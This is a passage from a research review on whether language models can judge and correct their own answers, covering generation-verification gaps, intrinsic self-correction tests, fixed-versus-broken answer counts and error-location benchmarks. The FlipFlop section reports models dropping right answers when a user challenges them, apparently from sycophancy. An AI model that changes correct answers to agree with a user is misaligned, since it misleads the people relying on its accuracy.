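When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model's own judgement improves its answers. DG-DIFF is a version of this gap in which the model keeps one answer from a small set.

Take a model that answers a certain question correctly 40% of the time. As a validator, it accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. It writes two answers, judges each separately and keeps the one it accepts, choosing at random if both get the same verdict. Out of 100 such pairs, on average:

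- In 16, both answers are right, so the choice is right.
- In 36, both are wrong, so the choice is wrong.
- In 48, one is right and one is wrong. The validator accepts only the right one 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6) and only the wrong one 4% of the time (0.1 × 0.4). It has to guess in the other 42%. It therefore ends up with the right answer in 75% of these pairs, which is 36 of them.

The model is now right 52 times out of 100, so the gap is 12 points. With a perfect validator, it would be right 64 times. With a validator that accepts everything, it would stay at 40, however well that validator scores on consistency.

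The same reasoning gives a formula. If p is the chance that a single answer is right, and b is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, the gap for best-of-two is

p(1 − p)(2b − 1)

Here b is 0.75, so the gap is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12. The gap is zero if the validator is at chance (b = 0.5). It is also zero if the model never or always gets the question right, no matter how good the validator is.

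Because a model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, Song and colleagues also define a relative gap. They divide the gain on each question by the room for improvement, then average over questions. In the example, the relative gap is 12/60, or 20%.

They measured both gaps in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers per question and discarding those with low scores. On two maths benchmarks, the smallest models had no positive gap with almost any judging method. Medium and large models always had one if they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. With one of these methods, scoring answers from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with the computation used in the models' original training, but the absolute gap did not.

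A further experiment suggests that this happens because a larger model is better at finding errors but also makes errors that are harder to find. Larger validators produced larger gaps when the generator was fixed, while larger generators produced smaller gaps when the validator was fixed.

These positive results on maths conflict less with *Self-[In]Correct* than they seem to. In that study, chat models had the largest losses on maths, while Song and colleagues used base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Song and colleagues got noisier results when they repeated some of their tests on instruction-trained models.

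Two other tasks gave results that the theory of computation would not predict. On 4 × 4 sudoku, where checking is much easier than solving, only the largest models had a substantial gap. Filtering raised Qwen-2-72B's score from 8.8% to 25.8% but did not help the 7-billion-parameter version, which could not carry out the check. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, every gap in the Qwen-2 family was below one point, even though the largest model answered 41% of the questions correctly.

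### The gap for facts

Davidson and colleagues dispute the claim that there is no gap between how well models judge facts and how well they produce them. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to judge a proposed answer before they could produce it, though with enough training production usually caught up. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly.

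Training on a changed fact, by contrast, updated the models' production more fully than their judgement. They stopped producing the old answer but still judged it correct, along with the new one.

A similar pattern appeared in commercial models tested on real facts that the web covers to different degrees. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When someone proposed a score, it accepted correct ones 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. If two people proposed different scores and one was right, the model would accept only the right one in 70% of cases and only the wrong one in 2.4%.

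On this account, a gap appears when a model has seen a fact often enough to recognise it but not often enough to recall it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because the models had seen the facts in Natural Questions often enough to recall them. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the two larger models' accuracies of 29% and 41%, unless each model knew some of the facts thoroughly and the others not at all.

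A difference in method may matter more. Davidson and colleagues supplied the incorrect candidates themselves, while Song and colleagues used candidates the model had produced. If GPT 5.4 judged its own wrong scores as well as it judged the supplied ones, keeping only the answers it accepts would raise its accuracy from 50% to about 87%. Davidson and colleagues did not test this, and there is reason to doubt that the model judges its own wrong scores as well.

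### Leniency towards one's own errors

The doubt comes from the medical image study by Jin and colleagues, in which all six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. The effect was smallest for Lingshu-7B and largest for MedGemma-1.5-4B. A validator that accepts half of the other models' errors would accept 70% of its own at Lingshu-7B's odds ratio and 90% at MedGemma-1.5-4B's. The estimates are based on 122,364 verdicts.

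A model might prefer its own answers whether they are right or wrong. To test this, Jin and colleagues had the six models judge 1,200 answers, half of them correct. The models favoured their own correct answers, but on average the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for their wrong ones (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). This difference varied widely between models. It was 26 points for Gemma-4-E4B and −7 for Phi-4-Multimodal, and only three of the six models showed a clear difference individually. General self-preference therefore explains part of the leniency, but probably not all of it.

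Validators this lenient give little basis for selecting among answers. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, the models accepted about 81% of their right answers and 74% of their wrong ones. In the earlier example, a validator with those acceptance rates would raise accuracy from 40% to less than 42%.

Shared blind spots would only partly explain why judging fails here. In a smaller experiment, Jin and colleagues asked five models whether a marked region lay left or right of the middle of an image, or above or below it. The models judged correctly 57% of the time when given the coordinate that settles the question, compared with 48% without it and 44% with a true but irrelevant coordinate. Relevant evidence helped, but the models still often failed when the prompt practically contained the answer. These models are small, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

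### When a failure to fix can count as unused knowledge

The clearest positive gaps occur where checking is simpler than solving and the model can do the check. Song and colleagues found such gaps on Sudoku for the largest models they tested, and on maths for medium and large ones. The models that Saunders and colleagues trained to judge also had positive gaps on summaries and 3-SAT. On factual questions, the advantage is large when someone else supplies the candidate answers but much smaller when models judge their own, with almost none on Natural Questions and at most about six points on TriviaQA. On medical images, judging is barely better than chance.

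A model that rejects its answer may fail to fix it because it rejects right answers as often as wrong ones, so its rejections give it no useful information for a revision. It may also fail because it never produces the right answer, as with ChatGPT and the seahorse emoji, and then even perfect rejections are not enough. A positive gap rules out both explanations, because it requires the model to sometimes get the answer right and to favour that answer in its verdicts when it does. Without a positive gap, a lack of knowledge is a simpler explanation for the failure.

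The gap also has to be positive on the kind of question the model fails to fix, since a positive average over a whole benchmark can come entirely from other questions. Even then, the validator may detect more than the generator could, because it reads a finished answer and gets a second round of computation.

A gap of zero can mean that the scoring method missed an ability the model has. Llama-3-8B had no positive gap on some maths tests when its score was the probability of the word "Correct", but it had one when it wrote out its reasoning before giving a score.

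## Testing self-correction without outside feedback

A positive generation-verification gap means that a model's judgements contain information that could improve its answers. Experimenters test whether the model uses that information by asking it to revise. In intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews and revises its own answer without being told whether or where it is wrong. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the test that most later work copies or disputes. The models they tested are now obsolete, but researchers still use the design.

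### Answer, review, answer again

The test uses three prompts:

1. The first asks the question, and the model answers with its reasoning.
2. The second asks for a review. One version reads "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer."
3. The third asks the model to answer again in the light of its review.

Huang and colleagues allowed up to two rounds of steps 2 and 3. The model has to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for the first answer and after each round.

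| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Common sense (CommonSenseQA) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 75.1 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 38.1 → 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 91.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 79.5 → 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 → 88.0 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 81.5 → 83.0 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 62.0 → 43.5 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 37.5 → 36.5 |

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, GPT-3.5 fell from 26% to 25% and GPT-4 from 49% to 43% after two rounds of self-correction. No model finished with a higher score than it started with on any task. Some of the losses are small, though. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets of maths and common-sense questions, but the other models answered only 200 of each, so GPT-4-Turbo's final losses amount to three maths questions and two common-sense ones.

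GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the maths questions. When it did change an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round on the maths questions. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) calculated from the published totals that GPT-4 could have fixed anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers, while changing between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones.

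### Fixed minus broken

Revision can change accuracy in only two ways:

new accuracy = old accuracy + wrong answers fixed − right answers broken

Each term is a share of all the questions. If A is the old accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the model fixes and b the share of right answers that it breaks, the change is

(1 − A) × f − A × b

A model that is 80% accurate gets 20 questions in 100 wrong. If it fixes 20% of those, it gains 4 right answers, but it loses 4 if it also changes 5% of its 80 right answers to wrong ones. At 95% accuracy, fixing 20% of the wrong answers gains only 1 in 100, so changing about 1% of the right answers to wrong ones cancels the gain. Reitich points out that a model at that accuracy ends up less accurate if it changes more than 1 in 19 of its right answers to wrong ones, even if it fixes every wrong answer.

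*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models, and two of its results show how much the effect of self-correction depends on initial accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B on school maths and Llama-3.1-70B on yes/no reading questions each fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 5.4% for the larger model. Yet the smaller model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points while the larger model's fell by 1.1, because the smaller one started at 17% and the larger one at 89%. A model with the smaller model's two rates and an initial accuracy of 95% would lose about 16 points.

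A reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, fixed 27 of its 99 wrong maths answers and broke 31 of its 1,220 right ones, for a net loss of four. It was far more likely to change a wrong answer into a right one than the reverse, and it still came out slightly behind. (Zhang capped the length of its reasoning traces, and about half of the first ones hit the cap, so the model might do better with more room.)

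To infer from a revision test whether a model recognises its errors, one has to separate how often it flags answers from how well it revises them. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) does this for a system that revises only the answers it doubts. The share of wrong answers it fixes is the share it flags times the share of those it corrects. The share of right answers it breaks is the share it flags by mistake times the share of those it makes wrong.

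Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right. It flags 30 of its 50 errors (60%) and corrects 15 of them. It also flags 38 of its right answers (4%) and changes 19 of them to wrong ones. Its score falls to 946, even though it flagged most of its errors and few of its right answers. A fall in accuracy after revision is therefore weak evidence that a strong model cannot recognise its mistakes.

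### Why earlier studies had reported gains

Several earlier papers had reported that self-correction works. Huang and colleagues traced the gains to three faults in the experiments.

Two methods, RCI and Reflexion, used the true answers to decide when to stop revising. The model therefore never revised a correct first answer, which sets the "broken" term to zero. With the true answers, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on maths and from 75.8% to 89.7% on common sense, where it had fallen sharply without them.

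The second of those figures is less impressive than it looks, because each common-sense question has only five options. A program that ignored the question and tried a new option each time its answer was marked wrong would fix a quarter of the errors in the first round and half of them after two. Starting from 75.8%, it would reach 87.9%. GPT-4 did worse than such a program, rising from 82% to 85.5% when the program would have reached 91%.

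Newer models can have the same problem. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested five models and found that when told an answer was wrong, most corrected it less often than a reshuffling baseline would. Much of the benefit of labeling answers right or wrong came from the models keeping 97% to 99.9% of their right answers.

The second fault was an unequal comparison. A model that answers, reviews its answer and answers again uses three calls, while the baseline uses one. Multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers, uses even more. A fair comparison is with a majority vote, which samples the same number of separate answers and picks the most common one. On GSM8K, debate between three copies of GPT-3.5 scored higher than a single answer but lower than a vote over the same number of answers. A single answer scored 76.7%. After one round,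 debate had used six answers and scored 83.2%, while a vote over six answers scored 85.3%. After a second round, debate scored 83.0% and a vote over nine answers scored 88.2%.

The third fault was a poor first prompt. In a test of Self-Refine, another early method, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly say that all of them had to appear. The model then had to identify the missing concepts in the review step. In the original report, coverage of the concepts rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues added an instruction to the first prompt to include all the concepts, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% on the first attempt. Adding the review step lowered coverage to 75.1%.

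### Reviews that push for a change

Huang and colleagues' own prompts have a related weakness. An instruction to "find problems" implies that there are some, which may lead a model to change its answer. They also tried milder prompts, including one that asked the model only to verify its answer and explain. With that prompt, GPT-4-Turbo ended with one fewer correct answer on each task than it started with, while Llama-2 still lost about 20 points on each.

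In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured how a challenge alone affects a model's answers. In their FlipFlop experiment, a model answers a classification question, a simulated user questions the answer, and the model confirms or changes it. The challenge is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Over 67,640 conversations with ten models, seven tasks and five challenges, the models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 points.

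The wording made a large difference. Scores fell by 8.1 points on average after "Are you sure?" and by 22.9 after "I don't think so, are you sure?" Only the first prompt resembles intrinsic self-correction. The second adds an opinion, so a model that then changes its answer may be agreeing with the user (sycophancy) without reconsidering the question.

All ten models were nevertheless more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, so its changes carried some information about which answers were wrong. But because it started at 88.4% accuracy, changing right answers lowered its score by about 9 points, and even if every wrong answer it changed had become right, that would have added only 3.5. Apologies were not a reliable sign that a model had changed its answer. Llama-2-7B apologised in 92.7% of its conversations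 and changed its answer in 69.4%, so in at least 23% it apologised but kept its answer.

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied to Huang and colleagues a year later in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*. In one example, GPT-3.5 is asked where to find a snake in tall grass and answers "field". When told to find problems with that answer, it responds that snakes also live in other places and changes its answer to "tropical forest". When asked neutrally to verify that the answer is the most appropriate one, it keeps "field".

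Liu and colleagues used the neutral wording and set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely next token. They also counted the changes in each direction.

| Model and task | Questions | "Find problems": broken / fixed | Neutral: broken / fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 1,221 | 149 / 32 | 11 / 12 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, maths | 200 | 14 / 4 | 2 / 3 |
| Mistral-7B, common sense | 1,221 | 31 / 41 | 3 / 11 |
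| Mistral-7B, maths | 1,319 | 47 / 51 | 11 / 26 |

The neutral wording prevented most of the damage, but GPT-3.5 also made far fewer successful corrections. On common sense questions, its net gain was one question in 1,221. Its average accuracy over six tasks rose from 74.8% to 75.9%, whereas the "find problems" wording had lowered it to 69.1%. The reply shows convincingly that the prompt caused much of the loss, but its evidence that models can self-correct is weaker, since a model that changes almost none of its answers will also avoid losses.

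Temperature affected the results less than the wording of the prompt did. Raising it from 0 to 1 turned GPT-3.5's gain of 0.1 points on common sense into a loss of 1.9, but made little difference to GPT-4-Turbo. The "find problems" prompt lowered GPT-3.5's score by 7.6 points at a temperature of 0 and 8.8 points at 1. Even the larger drop was far smaller than the fall to 38% that Huang and colleagues had reported for an earlier version of the model, so the 38% figure should not be taken as typical.

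Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to the extra text a review produces. Like a step-by-step prompt, a review gives the model more reasoning to draw on before it gives a final answer. When GPT-3.5 answered without reasoning first and then reviewed its answer, giving reasons before its verdict, its score rose from 75.4% to 75.9%. It also scored 75.9% with step-by-step reasoning and no review. If this explanation is right, a model can improve its answer without noticing an error in it.

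Some gains may come from how answers are scored rather than from changes in their content. In the same study, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 first scored 74.5% on school maths, well below the 3-billion-parameter version's 85.2%, then rose to 88.6% after review. One possible reason for the larger model's oddly low first score is that the scoring program could not read some of its answers, a problem that Chen and colleagues found is common. If a model runs out of space before it states its answer, the program marks it wrong, and a second attempt that ends properly counts as a correction.

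They separated these cases from the ones where both answers were readable. In the 12 combinations of model and task with a fair number of unreadable answers, changes in readability affected accuracy more than changes in the answers themselves. Changing the prompts so that fewer answers were cut off could turn an apparent loss into an apparent gain. In five tests on two much larger models, accuracy shifted by as much as 27.5 points, and none of the net change came from questions where both answers were readable. Zhang's 17% result for Llama-3.1-8B on school maths may be another such case.

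### Tasks on which a second look helps

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the field and concluded that no major study had shown a prompted model correcting itself on general tasks under fair conditions. They located the difficulty in the review. Models could usually improve an answer when they had reliable feedback, but they could not produce such feedback themselves. (Later tests separate the two by telling the model where its error is.)

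The survey names three conditions under which self-correction does work:

- The answer is much easier to check than to produce. A list of politicians born in New York can be checked one name at a time, and anyone can verify that a sum comes to 24.
- Reliable information comes from outside, for instance from running a piece of code.
- Developers have trained the model to give feedback, usually on a large set of examples.

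Only the first gives the model no outside help. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of self-correction on more recent models, with the temperature at zero. The tasks included SAT, the general form of the 3-SAT logic problem; BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks; and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge. The table gives accuracy before and after revision, in percent.

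| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

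(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the first three columns and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last.)

These results are very different from those of 2023. Accuracy rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons and fell slightly in the other two. Gemini, the strongest model, also improved, because it rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. On the open BBEH questions, it corrected 1.8% of all answers and made 0.4% wrong. Its gains were still the smallest in most columns. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model may already correct its errors while reasoning toward its first answer, leaving fewer for a later review to fix.

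The gains on SAT look most like real correction. Claude Haiku fixed 17.9% of all its answers and broke none, and no model broke more than 2.1%. On HLE, DeepSeek fixed 15% of all its answers and broke 8.5%. Only 13.5% had been right at first, so it abandoned 63% of its right answers. Claude Haiku abandoned 77%. The HLE results look more like answering from scratch, because a model that recognised which of its answers were right would have kept far more of them.

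Within BBEH, the gain tended to be larger on sub-tasks whose answers were rated easier to check. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated all 23 sub-tasks, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points on a puzzle about who is lying and fell by 4.3 points on film recommendations. The tested models' initial accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the gain (0.05).

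Self-correction led to mostly small gains in three word games, but Claude Haiku clearly got worse at Codenames. In this game, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Haiku replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini replaced 38.4% of its clues, and its score rose from 1.89 to 2.07. Haiku's high replacement rate suggests that it treated the request to review its clue as a request for a new one.

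Two of the old faults may remain in this study. First, Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote or repeated attempts using equal compute, an omission that matters most for HLE. Second, although they checked that the review prompts added no new information about the task, the SAT review prompt told the model to check the formula one clause at a time, while the first prompt only asked for true/false values that satisfied the whole formula. Some of the gain might have appeared at the first attempt if the first prompt had included the same instruction.

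Results also depend on the model and the task. In Zhang's study, revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes/no reading questions, for 10 of 28 on school maths and for 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. The answer format may matter too. On one multiple-choice task, *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that models changed few answers, keeping the right ones but seldom correcting the wrong ones. By contrast, on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, Claude Haiku corrected 12.75% of all answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong.

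### A checklist for a fair test

Most of these points come from Huang et al. and Kamoi et al. The points about neutral wording and unreadable answers come from later work.

- Give the model no information about whether its answer is right, including through the rule for when to stop.
- Put every requirement of the task in the first prompt, and let the model reason before its first answer.
- Word the review neutrally, and try more than one wording.
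- Report the answers fixed and the answers broken, along with the starting accuracy.
- Count separately the questions where the scoring program could not read one of the answers.
- Compare the result with a majority vote or fresh attempts that use as much computation.
- Score the review itself, on right answers as well as wrong ones.

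## Separating noticing, locating and repairing an error

When a model reviews a wrong answer and leaves it wrong, its score does not show whether it failed to notice, locate or repair the error. Experimenters can separate these cases by giving the model some correct information, which researchers call an oracle signal. If they tell the model where its first error is and the answer stays wrong, the model failed at repair. If they show it a correct solution and it still cannot say where another solution goes wrong, an inability to solve the problem does not explain the failure.

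### Giving the location of the error

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen et al., 2023) tested finding and repair separately. Its dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 reasoning traces that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five tasks: sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, arithmetic, and closing a sequence of brackets. Each trace is labeled with the first step that contains a logical mistake, or as having no mistake. A trace can contain a mistake and still end in the right answer. In one, PaLM 2 drops "hypochlorite" from its word list at the fourth step, then gives the correct list anyway.

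People without special training labelled four of the tasks and agreed almost perfectly. Models did much worse, and even the best of the five, GPT-4, gave the correct label only 52.9% of the time when it judged each step separately. PaLM 2, the only model looking for mistakes in its own traces, reached 24.7% at best. Asking GPT-4 to reason before each verdict raised its score on object tracking from 65.3% to 90.7%, but lowered it on logical deduction from 67.7% to 10.3%. The methods that generated more text also reported more mistakes in traces that had none.

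To test repair, Tyen and colleagues used a method they call backtracking:

1. PaLM 2 solves the problem, always choosing the most likely next token.
2. The experimenters look up the first wrong step and delete it, along with everything after it.
3. PaLM 2 writes that step again with random sampling. It gets up to eight tries to produce something different from the original.
4. PaLM 2 finishes the solution from the new step, again choosing the most likely token.

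For comparison, they also backtracked to a random location. The table gives the percentages of wrong answers that became right and of right answers that became wrong.

| Task | Fixed, true location | Fixed, random location | Broken, true location | Broken, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Object tracking | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
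| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck and that models' ability to correct them is robust. There is good support for the claim about finding mistakes, since models fixed 1.7 to 3.5 times as many answers with the true location of the mistake as with a random one. But "robust" overstates their ability to correct mistakes, because more than half of the wrong answers on every task stayed wrong even with the true location.

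The model also never learned that it had made an error. It continued from a correct beginning and could not repeat its old next step. Samanta and colleagues call the method's success unsurprising, because the method needs only the abilities the model used to write its first answer. The experiment shows that PaLM 2 can often finish a problem from a correct start, but not that it can use the knowledge that a step is wrong. The study did not compare the method with complete restarts, which would have shown how much the correct beginning contributed.

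Backtracking can lower accuracy even with a perfect locator if most answers are already right. Tyen and colleagues calculated that on object tracking, it would raise an initial accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an initial accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. They also simulated imperfect locators and found that backtracking needs a locator with about 60% to 70% accuracy to work on most tasks. A small classifier they trained to find mistakes reached at most 37.7% accuracy.

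### Why the first error is hard to find

The 2023 scores are out of date for good models. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reused the bracket traces as one of its tasks. GPT-4o found the first mistake 8% of the time, while two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, found it 56% and 55% of the time. Random guessing scored 1.4%. Training models to reason at length seems to help a great deal, though these models were checking another model's work.

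Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested whether six models could easily find an error when shown the correct solution. They used two sets of faulty solutions, one to school maths problems and one to harder problems. The table shows how often, in percent, three of the models named the first wrong step.

| Model | School maths: alone → with solution | Harder maths: alone → with solution |
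|---|---|---|
| Random step | 18.3 | 9.5 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9 → 62.4 | 24.1 → 39.5 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 → 63.6 | 39.3 → 43.7 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9 → 64.1 | 42.5 → 49.7 |

Even when shown the correct solution, the best model missed over a third of the errors in the easier set and half of those in the harder one. This is partly because two solutions to a problem can use different approaches, so their steps do not line up. Srivatsa and colleagues had the models first rewrite the correct solution in the style of the faulty one, which raised Llama3.1-405B's score on the harder set to 47.9%.

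The rewriting lowered the score of Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve maths problems. On school maths, it scored 45.0% without the solution, 30.4% with it and 19.1% with its own rewritten version. It often copied the original mistake into the rewrite and then made up later steps to reach the known answer. In one such case, it could solve the problem correctly by itself, including the step with the mistake. Across all the models, the ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to the ability to find the error in someone else's attempt.

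Errors can also be hard to locate because they become visible late. A step may follow sensibly from the earlier ones but cause a contradiction several steps later. A checker that reads forwards and stops at the first step that looks wrong will flag the later step instead. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones and can support the next. The method then rewrites each suspect step and checks whether the inconsistency disappears.

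On school maths, the method located between 68% and 81% of first errors, depending on the model, compared with 46% to 81% when a model simply read the whole trace. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 80.7% either way, but the method made it less likely to report errors in correct traces. On medical reasoning, where a wrong diagnosis can be followed by many plausible statements, no method located more than 45%. Srivatsa and colleagues similarly found that when a solution misread the question, models tended to place the error well after it occurred.

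A model can score low for reasons other than an inability to locate errors. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recognised 97.1% of correct school maths solutions but located the first error in only 4.8% of faulty ones. Picking a step at random scored 18.3% on Srivatsa and colleagues' school maths set. A score that far below chance may result from the model and the benchmark numbering the steps differently.

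Most of these tests use solutions written by someone else, which may be easier to check than the model's own. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B played a guessing game and then had to identify which of its inferences had wrongly excluded the target. It did worse than a separate program built for the task, perhaps because it was still making some of the misjudgements that had caused the failure. That explanation would fit Jin and colleagues' finding that models are lenient towards their own wrong answers.

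The format of the trace also matters. Samanta and colleagues had eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, write their reasoning one complete thought at a time, then name the first wrong thought in solutions known to be wrong. In 60% to 80% of cases, everything before the named thought was free of errors. When the models reasoned in ordinary continuous text and had to quote the faulty passage, this was true in 30% to 45% of cases. A new attempt was two to four times as likely to succeed from an error-free beginning as from one that still contained the mistake.

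These percentages are better for comparing the two formats than as absolute scores, because the reference for the first error came from three other models, which agreed on the exact thought in only 51% of cases. Samanta and colleagues report accuracy gains of 20% to 40% when an oracle judged the final answers. But with the oracle, the models could keep trying until they were right or ran out of attempts, and they kept every correct answer. Samanta and colleagues leave open whether the method is real self-correction or a more efficient way to resample.

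### Telling the model only that its answer is wrong

A verdict on the answer is a weaker oracle signal than the location of the error, because the model still has to find the error. *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, a July 2026 comparison of people and models, tested five models with and without such a verdict. Its mathematics task has 709 multiple-choice questions. Each gives a problem, an answer that may be wrong, and four rationales, and asks which rationale leads to that answer. The model then sees a first choice with an explanation, and either keeps the choice or changes it.

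Without a verdict on their choices, the models changed wrong choices 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they clearly had some information about which were wrong. Yet their accuracy hardly changed, with results ranging from a loss of 1.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to a gain of 0.5 points for DeepSeek-R1.

These two results are compatible because, as in the earlier revision tests, the models had many more right choices to lose than wrong ones to fix. If a model replaces a wrong choice by picking at random from the three remaining options, it must change wrong choices 9 times as often as right ones to break even at 75% accuracy, 12 times as often at 80% and 57 times as often at 95%. A model that changes wrong choices three times as often as right ones has some ability to notice errors, but far too little to improve its accuracy by revising.

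*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that, on HotpotQA questions of medium difficulty, reflection helped when most of a model's candidate answers were wrong and often did harm when half or more were right.

In the oracle test, the experimenters told each model whether its first choice was right or wrong, so the model didn't have to notice errors itself. Picking one of the other three options at random would fix 33.3% of the wrong choices, which is the resampling baseline. The table also gives approximate counts, calculated from each model's first-pass accuracy.

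| Model | Wrong first choices | Fixed after the verdict | Number fixed | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 41.3% | 15 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 121 | 37.2% | 45 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 33.4% | 47 | 47 |
| Mistral Large | 177 | 17.1% | 30 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 159 | 16.8% | 27 | 53 |

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* treats the two highest rates as genuine correction, but this is doubtful because DeepSeek-R1 beat guessing by about three questions and Claude by about five. The study averaged over ten runs, which reduces the noise from sampling but does not add questions.

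The two lowest rates, for Mistral and Llama, are much clearer. A model can do worse than guessing by keeping its answer after being told it is wrong, or by switching to another tempting wrong option. The published rates do not distinguish between these two behaviors. In either case, both models failed to repair errors that they did not have to notice themselves, because they had been told their answers were wrong.

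### Whether revision needs outside information

People who did the same mathematics task improved on their second pass, from 83% to 88% on average. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* explains the models' failure by the general principle that revising an answer without outside information cannot reduce uncertainty about the right one. But the people also revised their choices without outside information, so they could not have improved if the principle held for anyone who revises.

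The principle also rules out improvements that do occur. A step-by-step prompt adds no facts about the problem, yet it prevented most of GPT-4's errors in the snowballing study. Stav and colleagues found large gains from unaided revision on logic puzzles. A question can contain all the information needed to answer it, and a second pass gives the model more computation to work the answer out. The study's measure of "information gain" doesn't add independent support for the principle, because it is calculated from how often the model gives the right answer, as the study acknowledges. A gain near zero therefore restates the flat accuracy without explaining it.

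One of the study's results also counts against the principle. On a test of reasoning about time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% when it revised its answer and 53.0% when it answered afresh (p = 0.002). This conflicts with the study's statement that no model improved significantly over a fresh attempt.

The difference between people and models may be due more to the test's format. Respondents had to give their choice first, then a comment of one or two sentences. People can think before they answer, but four of the five models had no reasoning trace, so they chose before writing any reasons. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, was the only model to improve on the mathematics task.

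The experimenters also presented the earlier answer as another annotator's, even when it was the model's own, and asked whether the model agreed. This is an odd test of self-correction and may invite disagreement. When they used a more neutral prompt for rating film reviews, the models changed far fewer ratings and lost less accuracy.

The human figures also need caution. The study's measurements of agreement between annotators use a second pass that combines people revising their own answers with people revising someone else's. If the accuracy figures do the same, some of those people had outside information, namely another person's answer. The accuracy of the human majority vote rose from 90.3% to 97.6%, but part of that rise may come from having more votes, since the second pass had about nine annotations per question and the first had four.

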